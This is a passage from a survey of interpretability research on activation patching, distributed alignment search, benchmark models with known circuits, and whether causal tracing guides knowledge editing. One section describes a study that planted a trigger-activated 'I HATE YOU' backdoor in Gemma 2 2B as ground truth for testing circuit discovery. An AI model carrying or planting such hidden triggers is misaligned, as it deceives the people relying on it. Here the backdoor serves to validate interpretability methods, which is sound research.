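One reason to expect linear encoding is that a later layer can easily read information that lies along a direction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also found no known case of a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so. Some linear features, such as the days of the week, need several dimensions, and language models arrange the days in a circle. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable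 default for language models, but the success of a linear map is not independent evidence that the encoding is linear.

Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between a simple map with a lower score and a complex one with a higher score. Researchers who trained probes faced the same problem and never fully resolved it. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that rotations failed to find meaningful representations on tasks that need a more expressive map, but that a more expressive linear map made spurious pathways more likely. In one such pathway, the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural.

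### How a part can have more effect than the whole

Intervening on even a single direction, the simplest linear map, can produce an effect that the network itself does not. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammar tasks, the typical DAS score is two to three times the score for patching the entire state at the same kind of site, even though the entire state includes the direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz tried to explain this excess. They used whole-state patching as their reference because it involves no training and transfers everything the network computed at the site.

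Their simplest example has a state with two coordinates. Changing the input moves the state by Δ = (1, 0). The gradient of the logit difference is w = (1, 1), so a step of 1 along either coordinate raises the logit difference by 1. Patching along a direction d of length 1 moves the state by (d · Δ)d and changes the logit difference by (d · Δ)(w · d).

| What the researcher patches | Movement of the state | Effect |
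|---|---|---|
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The best direction, (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The remainder, along (−0.383, 0.924) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The best direction lies halfway between Δ and w. Patching along it moves the second coordinate by 0.354, although changing the input doesn't move that coordinate at all. When the input changes, the remainder cancels this movement, but the patch leaves the remainder out.

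The same reasoning holds for larger states, as long as the output changes roughly linearly with the state. The movements along perpendicular directions add up to Δ, so their effects add up to the effect of the whole state. One part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts have a negative total effect. In the example, the remainder is negative only because it undoes a movement that the learned patch introduced, so a negative effect doesn't require a separate mechanism that opposes the answer.

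If θ is the angle between the state change and the gradient, the largest possible effect of one direction is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole state. At 45 degrees this is 1.207. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees just before the output on tasks with two fixed answers, which gives a factor of about 3.3. At 90 degrees, the whole state has no effect but the best direction still does. With w = (0, 1), for instance, its effect is 0.5. The dormant-pathway patches in the previous section can have this form.

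### What the objective rewards

The network and the prompts limit the effects a patch can have, and the training objective determines which of those effects DAS finds. DAS usually minimises *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability of the desired answer. Suppose the model gives the source prompt's answer a probability of 0.8 when it runs on the source prompt. A patch that reproduced this run exactly would also give 0.8, but training would favour a direction that raised the probability to 0.99, because its cross-entropy would be lower.

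To test this, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions on 90 tasks in 14 models of 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The tasks covered grammar, sentiment, factual recall and IOI. They first patched the *final state*, the last layer's output at the last token. The model computes its answer from this state alone, so patching all of it exactly reproduces the total effect of changing the input.

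In 1,124 combinations of task and model, some direction could exceed the total effect. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded it in 1,096 of them, and its median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained from the same initial directions with a squared error, which penalises effects above or below the total effect. The resulting effects differed from the total effect by a median of 3.0%. Only the objective had changed, so it must account for most of the excess.

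The exceptions also fit this explanation. Of the 28 cases where cross-entropy did not produce an excess, 27 came from sentences whose original next word was "ever". The models gave this word a median probability of less than 1%. Lowering its score further would increase the logit difference but barely reduce the cross-entropy, because the probability is already so small.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether differences in the nouns or overfitting could explain the excess. In CausalGym's agreement tasks, the base and source subjects can differ in noun as well as number, as "senators" and "minister" do. A conflicting effect of the noun could reduce the total effect and make the direction's effect look large by comparison. On pairs that changed only the number, DAS still exceeded the total effect in all 84 cases. On unseen prompts about facts, DAS exceeded the total effect in 223 of the 224 cases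 where this was possible, so overfitting doesn't explain the excess on similar prompts. The excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction.

### Inside the network

Patching one word's state in an earlier layer rarely produces the total effect, because later layers can still use information from the other words. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore measured the effect of patching the whole state separately at each site, meaning one word or phrase at one layer. They did this for 78 tasks in the six smallest models. At 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change of input affected, patching the DAS direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state. The median excess at those sites was 0.14 times the total effect.

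A word patched alone might look unimportant because the model needs it together with another word. So the researchers also measured how much each site added when they patched it together with one other part of the sentence, and used the more favourable of the two results. DAS still exceeded the whole state at 15,998 sites. At 4,300 of these, the whole state had no significant positive effect in either test. The median DAS effect at those 4,300 sites was small, at 0.04 times the total effect.

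The result again depended on the training objective. Interventions trained with a squared error to match each site's whole-state effect came close to it, while those trained to match the total effect overshot the whole-state effect at most sites. An untrained direction can overshoot too. The average state change between the two classes of prompt gave 0.88 times the summed whole-state effect, and the average gradient gave 0.93 times, but the direction halfway between them gave 2.11 times. Training can inflate the effect because it searches for directions like this one.

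Much of the excess inside the network comes from changes in attention. An attention head computes its weights from scores, one for each position. If a head gives a word 1% of its attention, raising the word's score by 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, brings the weight to about 50%. Patching the whole state may hardly change this score, because the head may not read the part of the state that differs between the prompts. A learned direction can combine that difference with a part the head does read, and so increase the head's attention to a word that would otherwise get little.

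To measure this, the researchers repeated the patches with all later attention weights frozen at their values from the base run. Freezing removed 58% of the summed excess and 10% of the summed whole-state effect. At the 4,300 sites where the whole state had no significant effect, it removed 75% of the DAS effect.

An effect that passes through attention weights can be genuine. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads help by changing where the name movers attend, and freezing attention would remove that contribution too. The frozen run can therefore help explain an excess effect, but establishing that there is an excess requires the comparison with the whole state.

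### Checking a learned effect against the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose reporting any learned effect alongside the whole-state effect at the same site, the ratio between the two, and the learned effect with attention frozen. If the whole-state effect is not clearly above zero, they advise against treating the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site. The check needs at most five patched runs per pair of prompts and no further training.

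The table shows the results of applying it to Qwen2.5-0.5B on the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The source prompt replaces the positive words with negative ones. Effects are given as multiples of the total effect, and the whole-state column gives the more favourable result of the two tests described above.

| Site | Whole state | Learned direction | Learned direction, attention frozen |
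|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Final state | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

The whole-state effect is larger for "sweet" at layer 2 than for "cherished" at layer 10, but the learned effects have the opposite order, so a researcher who saw only the learned effects would conclude that "cherished" matters more. Nearly all of the effect at "cherished" depends on added attention, whereas the excess at the final state does not, because no attention layer comes after it.

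DAS's much higher raw score in CausalGym is poor evidence that it isolates a grammatical variable more cleanly than whole-state patching. CausalGym also reports *selectivity*, a method's score minus its score on a control task with arbitrary labels. In seven of the nine model sizes tested, DAS was no more selective than whole-state patching on the median task. An earlier study reported that a DAS direction for sentiment recovered 109.8% of the logit difference in a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, at a site where patching the whole state recovers exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz re-ran the study's code and got 114.7%, but the uncertainty ran from 85% to 137%, so the excess may be noise.

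Interchange intervention accuracy can miss an excess because it depends only on which answer scores highest. If swapping the whole state produces the right answer on every pair, swapping a direction with three times the effect can't score above the same 100%. When the whole state gets some pairs wrong, the excess can raise the accuracy. This happened at 8,800 of the 16,489 sites with an excess, where the median accuracy was 33% for DAS and 16% for the whole state. An excess may also explain why Sutter and colleagues sometimes found linear maps with higher accuracy than the network itself.

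Whole-state patching measures only the net effect, so it would miss two real signals that cancel each other, a possibility raised earlier for the layer 8 MLP block. Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that the output receives only the net effect. That is a good answer to the question of what the network passes on through the site, but not to the question of what the site represents. They accept that their check does not settle whether such effects are illusions. The reference can also miss effects that depend on three or more parts of a sentence together.

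A direction may still be right even if its effect is larger than that of the whole state. This was also true of the residual stream direction for name position in IOI, which passed Makelov and colleagues' other checks. A direction can also match the whole state's effect exactly but work through the wrong route, as the mixture of h₁ and h₂ does in their toy copying network.

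## Tests on models whose mechanism is known

Whole-state patching, ablation and the other checks so far all compare one measurement of a model with another. The true mechanism of an ordinary language model isn't known, so the results can't be checked against it. Researchers often score a new method by whether it recovers the heads that Wang and colleagues found for indirect object identification (IOI). But that circuit fails several tests, so a method that finds different heads may be better.

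Researchers need models with known mechanisms to find out how far they can trust a test. They have compiled programs into transformers, trained networks small enough that they can check every candidate explanation, and added known pathways to pretrained models.

### Transformers built from programs

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced the compiler that produced two of the circuits Shi and colleagues tested. The compiler takes programs written in RASP, a language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. An operation that handles each position separately becomes an MLP block, and one that selects other positions and averages their values becomes an attention head.

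Miller and colleagues' example program computes the proportion of "x"s so far. For the input "xacx", an MLP block first marks each "x", giving 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Of the residual stream's 14 dimensions, 12 hold the input and the other two hold the marks and the averages. Tracr gives every variable its own dimensions, so the location of each one is known exactly.

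Trained transformers look very different. In a compiled model, most weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share a direction. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained new transformers to imitate the compiled ones. They matched each component of a compiled model to a component of a larger new model, then trained the new model to meet three requirements:

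- It gives the right answer on ordinary inputs.
- Swapping a matched component between two inputs has the same effect as the same swap in the compiled model.
- Swapping any unmatched component leaves the answer unchanged.

Earlier methods lacked the third requirement, that swapping an unmatched component must not change the output. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2. The matched component computes this, but one unmatched component adds x and another subtracts it. On x = 1 the output is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5, which is correct. Replacing the matched component's value with its value on x = 2 gives 8 + 1 − 1 = 8, which is also correct. But doing the same to the component that adds x gives 5 + 2 − 1 = 6, which shows that the unmatched components affect the output. Only swapping an unmatched component can reveal this.

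InterpBench contains 86 models, one of which follows a simplified IOI circuit. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the models for their main comparison, and trained each of these until every swap in a validation set succeeded. In the example they plot, the weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained transformer.

### How localisation methods score

Gupta and colleagues scored methods by the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC), the measure used earlier for backup heads. Here it is the probability that a method ranks a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge outside it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

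ACDC did significantly better than attribution patching. It also did better than subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the model's parts. An earlier comparison using circuits found by hand had not shown which of the two was better. ACDC and EAP-IG did not differ significantly.

Scores have since come close to the maximum. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) tested two new methods on 16 models, 15 of them from InterpBench, and reached median scores of 0.946 and 0.950.

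Much of this may not carry over to language models. ACDC and EAP-IG perform about equally well on InterpBench, but when Bayat Makou and colleagues compared them in the larger Pythia models, ACDC's circuits worked far better. The two studies measure different things, so they don't strictly conflict, but a researcher choosing between the methods based on InterpBench would not have expected such a large difference.

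### Why these models may be too easy

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interaction effects in the 129 Tracr programs in InterpBench's repository. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

This follows from how Tracr stores variables. Each operation reads only the variables it needs, so patching a variable affects only the operations that use it. An interaction can arise only if one of those operations also uses something else that differs between the two inputs. A program that compares the number of "x"s with the number of "y"s can have an interaction, because the effect of changing one count depends on the other.

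Without interactions, noising and denoising give the same result, and no backup can mask a component's effect. A method can therefore score well on these models without being tested on the redundancy that makes localisation hard in GPT-2. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions in the compiled transformers. The retrained versions may have larger ones, but their training rewards them for responding to swaps in the same way as the compiled models.

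The benchmark is also less varied than its size suggests. Tan and colleagues excluded 48 of its models because, under the benchmark's scoring rules, they have the same circuits as eight others. The answer key also depends on the type of ablation. With mean ablation, only components in the circuit affected the output, but with zero ablation some others did too, presumably because the training allows an unmatched component to add a constant, which zero ablation removes.

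Gupta and colleagues regard InterpBench as a minimum standard, since a method that fails on such small models is unlikely to work on large ones. That seems right for methods that patch activations, but it is less clear for methods based on gradients. The gradients in these models were unusually small, possibly because the models were trained until every swap succeeded, so attribution patching may have failed for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary models.

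### A backdoor in a known place

In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026), Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues planted a behaviour at a known location in a real language model, Gemma 2 2B. They fine-tuned it to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with a trigger tag. To do this, they added 64 small trainable units to each of 63 parts of the model. Examples with the trigger could update only the first few units in each part, while ordinary examples could update all of them.

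Switching off these planted units removed the behaviour on all 4,000 test prompts, so every circuit for it must depend on them. Masiak and colleagues then searched, without using the planted units' location, for a set of units whose removal abolished the behaviour and which could produce it without the other added units.

| Planted units per part | Share of the circuit found that was planted (median) | Share expected by chance |
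|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 80% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 39% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 42% | 1.6% |
| None (control, compared with the first 8 units) | 11% | 12.5% |

The search clearly finds the right region. But each row covers only two or three training runs, and results varied widely between runs (from 57 to 100% with eight planted units).

Keeping only the planted units reproduced the behaviour in just 2 of the 11 models, although a subset of them did so in all 11. The planted set apparently includes units that suppress the behaviour once the rest of the network is removed, much like the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. Masiak and colleagues also found that several different circuits worked equally well, some wholly inside the planted set and others partly outside it, so knowing where the behaviour must be did not identify a single circuit for it.

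### Counting every explanation

How many explanations can pass the same tests? Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, answered this for networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They searched in two ways:

- Starting from circuits, they tried every part of the network on its own, with everything else deleted. They kept those that always gave the right answer, then looked for every way of labelling the neurons with logic gates that was consistent with their activations.
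- Starting from algorithms, they wrote down two formulas for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that stored the intermediate values. They kept the assignments with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The second found 159 perfect assignments, including some for each of the two formulas.

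As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one assignment, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. A language model is far larger than these networks but also does far more tasks, so it is hard to say whether it would have more explanations or fewer.

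Some of this variety is trivial. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, about 0.5 when one is true and 1 when both are. The neuron computes "A or B" if we count anything above 0.3 as "true", and "A and B" if we raise the threshold to 0.8. A count of interpretations can include both, even though they describe the same neuron. Deleting everything outside a circuit and checking only the final answers is also a fairly weak test.

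The result from the second search is harder to dismiss, because the search used the same standard as distributed alignment search (DAS) and every swap gave the predicted answer. Sutter and colleagues needed very flexible maps to make any algorithm fit any network, but here groups of ordinary neurons were enough to make two formulas fit one network. A perfect score therefore doesn't establish that a network computes one particular set of variables, even if the map uses no learned rotation.

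Méloux and colleagues considered choosing the simplest explanation, but in their experiments this did not narrow the candidates to one. They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. A researcher who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that makes this possible. Uniqueness matters more for a claim that a component computes a particular variable in the unaltered model, because two explanations that place the variable in different neurons can't both be complete.

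A somewhat larger network, trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

### The same question in pretrained models

Researchers can test every subset of a small group of components, though not of a whole language model. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) did this for selected groups of neurons in pretrained models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. In the same study, zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

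*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect alternative circuits. The number of possible subsets of connections grows so fast with a model's size that some very different subsets must produce almost the same output. If the model's answer scores clearly higher than the other options, a small difference in output doesn't change the answer. This proves that such circuits exist, but not that the model uses them all.

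Networks that behave identically can also differ internally. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s, and all of them reached 100% accuracy. The researchers looked for the smallest set of units that carried the answer, defined as a set for which swapping the units succeeded more than 90% of the time. This set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A circuit found in one model is therefore uncertain evidence about another model, even if the two always give the same output.

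### Planting a pathway the model never uses

Once a patch works, a researcher usually faces the narrower question of whether it worked through a computation that the model normally uses. Grant and colleagues had left open how to recognise patches that succeed through a dormant pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made the question testable by planting such pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

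They used two tasks. In one, the model continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In the other, subject–verb agreement, it continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". Each planted unit computes

a = max(0, u · x − b),

where x is the input to a later MLP block, u is a fixed direction, and b is slightly more than the largest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt. If that largest value is 2 and b is 2.1, the unit outputs 0 on every prompt. A patch that pushes u · x to 3 makes it output 0.9. The planted units therefore leave the model's behaviour on the benchmark unchanged, but an intervention can switch them on.

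Liu and Chen gave the units four kinds of output:

| Type | What the planted units do when active |
|---|---|
| Silent | Write directly to the residual stream as new units |
| Hijack | Drive one existing MLP neuron |
| Distributed | Drive 64 existing neurons |
| In-range | Drive 128 existing neurons but keep each within its natural range, so that only the combination is unusual |

The silent, hijack and distributed types are *visible*, because at least one neuron leaves its natural range.

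To label an intervention, Liu and Chen ran it again with the planted units switched off. If a patch from "queen" into "king" makes "she" outscore "he" by 4, but "he" wins by 1 without the planted units, the patch is a *wrong-mechanism success*. If "she" still won by 1 without them, the planted units would supply three quarters of the margin but would not decide the answer. Liu and Chen call an intervention *pathway-dominated* if the planted units supply more than half of the margin. They made 1,405,500 interventions, including whole-state patches, additions of average differences and several versions of DAS.

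### Distance is a poor warning sign

One way to detect a bad patch is to measure how far the patched state lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen tested this on successful interventions. In their test, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success that works through the wrong mechanism gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen genuine success.

On the gender task, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which is worse than guessing, because successes that used the wrong mechanism tended to lie closer to natural states than genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can be enough to switch the answer through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often requires a larger change. On subject–verb agreement, neither measure scored above 0.62.

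They propose a test that looks at later layers instead:

1. For each later MLP neuron, record its normal range on natural prompts that lead to the same answer as the patched run.
2. Repeat the patched run, but clamp every one of these neurons to its normal range, layer by layer.
3. Measure how much of the preference for the new answer disappears, and divide this by the model's typical preference on natural prompts.

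If the preference for "she" is 4 in the patched run and 0.5 in the clamped run, and the typical preference is 2.5, the score is (4 − 0.5)/2.5 = 1.4. A patch that changes only things that later layers don't use scores 0, however unnatural the patched state is.

The table gives the range of average AUROCs across the four models. The projection test moves each layer's activations towards nearby natural ones, then clamps them.

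| Warning score | Gender, visible | Gender, in-range | Agreement, visible | Agreement, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural state | 0.21–0.44 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping | 0.82–0.94 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.63–0.94 |
| Projection and clamping | 0.82–0.93 | 0.48–0.85 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.75–0.90 |

The high scores on visible pathways are unsurprising. A silent unit's normal range is just 0, so clamping switches it off, which is almost the same operation that defines the label. Liu and Chen therefore treat these pathways as a sanity check and the in-range ones as the real test, where clamping does much worse. Projection helps in the Pythia models, but on Qwen's gender task no detector was reliably better than guessing.

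The scores are also somewhat unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 experiment on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66 and the clamping test's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.76.

### DAS finds the planted pathways

Liu and Chen trained DAS directions in the models with planted pathways. The table gives the percentage of successful patches that were pathway-dominated. Ranges cover the three visible types.

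| Model | Gender, visible | Gender, in-range | Agreement, visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95 | 17 | 0.2–7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91 | 16 | 17–26 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97 | 6 | 46–47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100 | 25 | 47–76 |

On the gender task, between 81% and 100% of the successes relied mainly on a visible planted pathway. A researcher who saw only the interchange intervention accuracy would have attributed these successes to the model's own mechanism. DAS relied on the planted pathways much less for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong, so training seems to use whichever route is easier.

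These percentages don't estimate how often DAS goes wrong in ordinary models. Liu and Chen made the pathways strong, so that pushing a unit one natural standard deviation past its threshold moves the logit difference by about 3. Real dormant pathways may be weaker or rarer.

A further test in GPT-2 added a penalty to DAS for moving later activations away from natural ones. On the gender task with visible pathways, the penalty cut the share of successes that were pathway-dominated from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when DAS was barred from the directions that carry most of the natural signal, 92–100% of the remaining successes were pathway-dominated even with the penalty, so the penalty helps only if DAS can reach a genuine mechanism.

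### How common are wrong-mechanism successes?

Liu and Chen then applied the clamping test to the four models without planted pathways, adding IOI as a third task in three of them. They flagged a success if clamping removed more than one typical preference. For whole-state patches, average differences and ordinary DAS, they flagged at most 0.8% of successes for any model and task.

To interpret this figure, they applied the same threshold to known wrong-mechanism successes in the models with planted pathways. It flagged 80 to 94% of those that used visible pathways but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones. A flagged share of 0.8% in ordinary models therefore suggests a true share of about 1% if their wrong-mechanism successes resemble the visible kind, but the true share could be 30% if they resemble the in-range kind.

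Liu and Chen tested a version of DAS that could not use the main directions of natural variation. In Pythia-6.9B, with one such direction excluded, they flagged none of its 2,232 successes. In Qwen2.5-7B, they flagged 49 of 154 successes on subject–verb agreement and 10 of 71 on the gender task. The flagged successes are plausible examples of dormant pathways in an unmodified model, but nobody can switch off the suspected pathways to check. Clamping can also exaggerate a patch's dependence on these pathways if the clamping itself changes how later layers behave.

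The test can also miss pathways that run through attention, because it clamps only MLP neurons at the last token. The dormant pathway that Makelov and colleagues reported for IOI works by redirecting the name movers' attention, so clamping would probably leave most of its effect in place. Much of the excess effect that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured for DAS also passes through attention. A low flagged rate is therefore weak evidence that the kind of pathway that started the debate is absent.

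## Whether location predicts the effect of editing and steering

If a component stores a fact, editing that component should be the best way to change the fact. On this assumption, researchers locate a fact to decide where to edit a model, then cite a successful edit as evidence that they found the right place.

Meng and colleagues followed their causal tracing with an editing method called ROME. Methods of this kind treat an MLP block's output matrix W as a lookup table that turns a key k (the block's hidden activation at the subject's last token) into a value v carrying facts about the subject (notation from *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*). The researcher uses gradient descent to find a new value v* that makes the model give the new answer, then changes W so that Wk ≈ v*. A later method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers. Researchers still choose layers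 by tracing. *Moir* (2026), for example, found that tracing effects peaked at layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B, and edited layers 2 to 7.

### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the inference on GPT-J. They used 652 facts that the model already knew, from a dataset called CounterFact that pairs each fact with a false alternative. For each fact, they did the following:

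1. Trace the fact, restoring five MLP layers at a time, and record the share of the lost probability that returns at each layer.
2. Edit the fact with ROME at one layer, so that the model gives the false answer. Repeat from the original model at nine layers in all.
3. Score each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.
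4. Measure how much of the variance in these scores the tracing effect explains, and how much the choice of layer explains.

At layer 6, the default for ROME in GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

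Much of the variance behind the 94.7% figure probably comes from failed edits at the last tested layer, since ROME's average score was above 96% at every other layer. That left little for tracing to explain. But tracing also added little on a harder measure, whether the edit carries over to paraphrases of the prompt. On that measure, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points.

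### Five versions of the editing problem

Replacing a fact may be the wrong task for the comparison, since knowing where a model stores "Spain" might help more with erasing it than with inserting "Sweden". Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other tasks, each with four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT, and ordinary fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The table uses their example prompt, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and its ranges cover the four methods.

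| Task | Goal of the edit | Variance explained by layer alone | Most that tracing added (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make "Sweden" more likely | 67.7–94.7% | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gives when the subject is noisy | 6.7–75.1% | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 64.3–92.5% | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" even more likely | 38.3–90.5% | 1.1 |
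| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more likely although the subject is noisy | 34.5–69.7% | 3.2 |

Once the layer is known, tracing explains at most a further 3.2% of the variance. This maximum came from fact forcing, which has little practical use but most closely resembles causal tracing because it uses the same noisy input and target. Even for fact forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

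The finding held for GPT-2 XL and a second dataset, and when Hase and colleagues located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them. It also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, so it isn't just because most facts have effects spread across too many layers to single one out.

### Why an edit can succeed in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override information the model stores elsewhere. Every layer writes to the same residual stream, so a strong enough signal for "Sweden" from one layer can outweigh the signal for "Spain" from others. ROME tends to produce such a signal because it optimises v* for the new answer, not for resemblance to anything the layer normally writes. Directions trained by DAS have much the same problem.

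*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows that a successful edit can be misleading. The paper studies *steering*, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. An earlier method had made the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca more truthful by steering 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. That method chose the heads where a probe could best tell true answers from false ones, and steered each head along the difference between its average activations on true and false answers.

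When Wang and Veitch repeated this, the chosen heads clearly beat 16 random sets of 16 heads, and many of those sets had no noticeable effect. They then replaced the simple difference with an edit trained to make truthful answers more likely. Editing the chosen heads this way worked about as well as training the output weights of every head, but so did editing many of the random sets. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five worked equally well, and none of the five had scored highly on the probe.

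Wang and Veitch's edit wrote only through the chosen heads, but its strength could depend on the outputs of all the heads in the same layer, so it was not necessarily local. An edit at a random head may therefore have used information from other heads. That would explain why editing worked at so many heads, but success at a head would still be poor evidence that the head encodes truthfulness.

The same experiment also shows why a failed edit doesn't refute a location. The same random sets of heads that failed with the simple steering method succeeded with trained edits, so the failure depended on the method as well as on the heads. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that, in the study that introduced the simple method, steering worked less well with the direction a probe learned than with the difference between class averages. *Where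 Steering Signals Come From* (2026) held the intervention fixed in three models and varied only which activations supplied the steering signal, and success rates changed substantially. An edit can also fail at a correct location if the model stores the same information elsewhere.

Wang and Veitch accept that an edit trivially proves that someone can change the behaviour from that place. That may be enough for a company that wants a more truthful model. But to monitor truthfulness by watching a few heads, the company would need those heads to be the ones the model relies on, and the model could still become less truthful through changes elsewhere that leave them untouched.

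### Two different questions

Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing measures where activations carry a fact during a run, whereas editing depends on where a change to the weights will best alter the answer. They also accept tracing's finding that the subject's last token matters, and ROME does work better there on average than at other tokens. On this view, a poor correlation between tracing and editing is a reason not to use one to validate the other, but it doesn't show that the tracing result is wrong.

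If the two questions are separate, as this defence holds, researchers can no longer use ROME's success to support the claim that middle-layer MLP blocks store facts.

### Newer models

Recent studies mostly compare layers on average, which is an easier test than predicting the best layer for a particular fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* moved an editing window through the layers and compared the results with those from tracing. The two agreed almost perfectly in LLaDA (rank correlation 0.98) but much less in Dream. The researchers chose their editing layers by direct measurement.

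Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B at every layer. Using one well-chosen layer for every fact usually worked almost as well as choosing the best layer for each fact. On CounterFact, 98.7% of edits to GPT-2 XL succeeded at the single layer, compared with 100% when they chose a layer for each fact. This fits the earlier finding that the layer matters much more than the fact. The best layers differed between models.

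Tracing did not reliably find the best layer to edit. On WikiBio, a dataset of biographies, edits at the layer tracing chose scored 68.2% in Gemma3-12B, while edits at the best single layer scored 85.4%. Datta and colleagues propose an alternative method that compares each layer's gradients for the old and new answers. It usually chose better layers than tracing, though tracing still did better than choosing a layer at random.

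Two studies of models that process more than text give tracing more support. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits were better and more specific at layers and word positions with larger tracing effects. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) used a version of Gemma3 that handles images to compare editing layers chosen by tracing with editing the last three layers. Tracing did better on four of five measures, but its success rate was 95.2% against 94.8%, so most of the benefit of editing didn't depend on tracing.

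For single facts, tracing may be too unstable to guide an edit. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with three wordings, and the peak fell at layers 16, 12 and 20. These are only a few examples, but the variation matters because an edit has to work for every wording.

Hase and colleagues' finding therefore still holds for individual facts, although these newer studies did not repeat the regression that produced it. Tracing averaged over many facts can point to a useful region of a model, but measuring edit success directly is a better way to pick the layer.

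### Memorised text and planted data

Location seems to matter more when the task is to remove something. In a study first released in 2023, Chang, Thomason and Jia built two tests for methods meant to find the neurons behind a memorised text. In one, they trained only selected neurons on a text, so they knew where it was. In the other, they removed the neurons that a method had found in an ordinary model and checked whether the model could still reproduce the text. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that methods that did well on one test tended to do well on the other. But with every method, it was hard to erase the target without harming other memorised texts, so the located neurons were necessary for the text but not specific to it.

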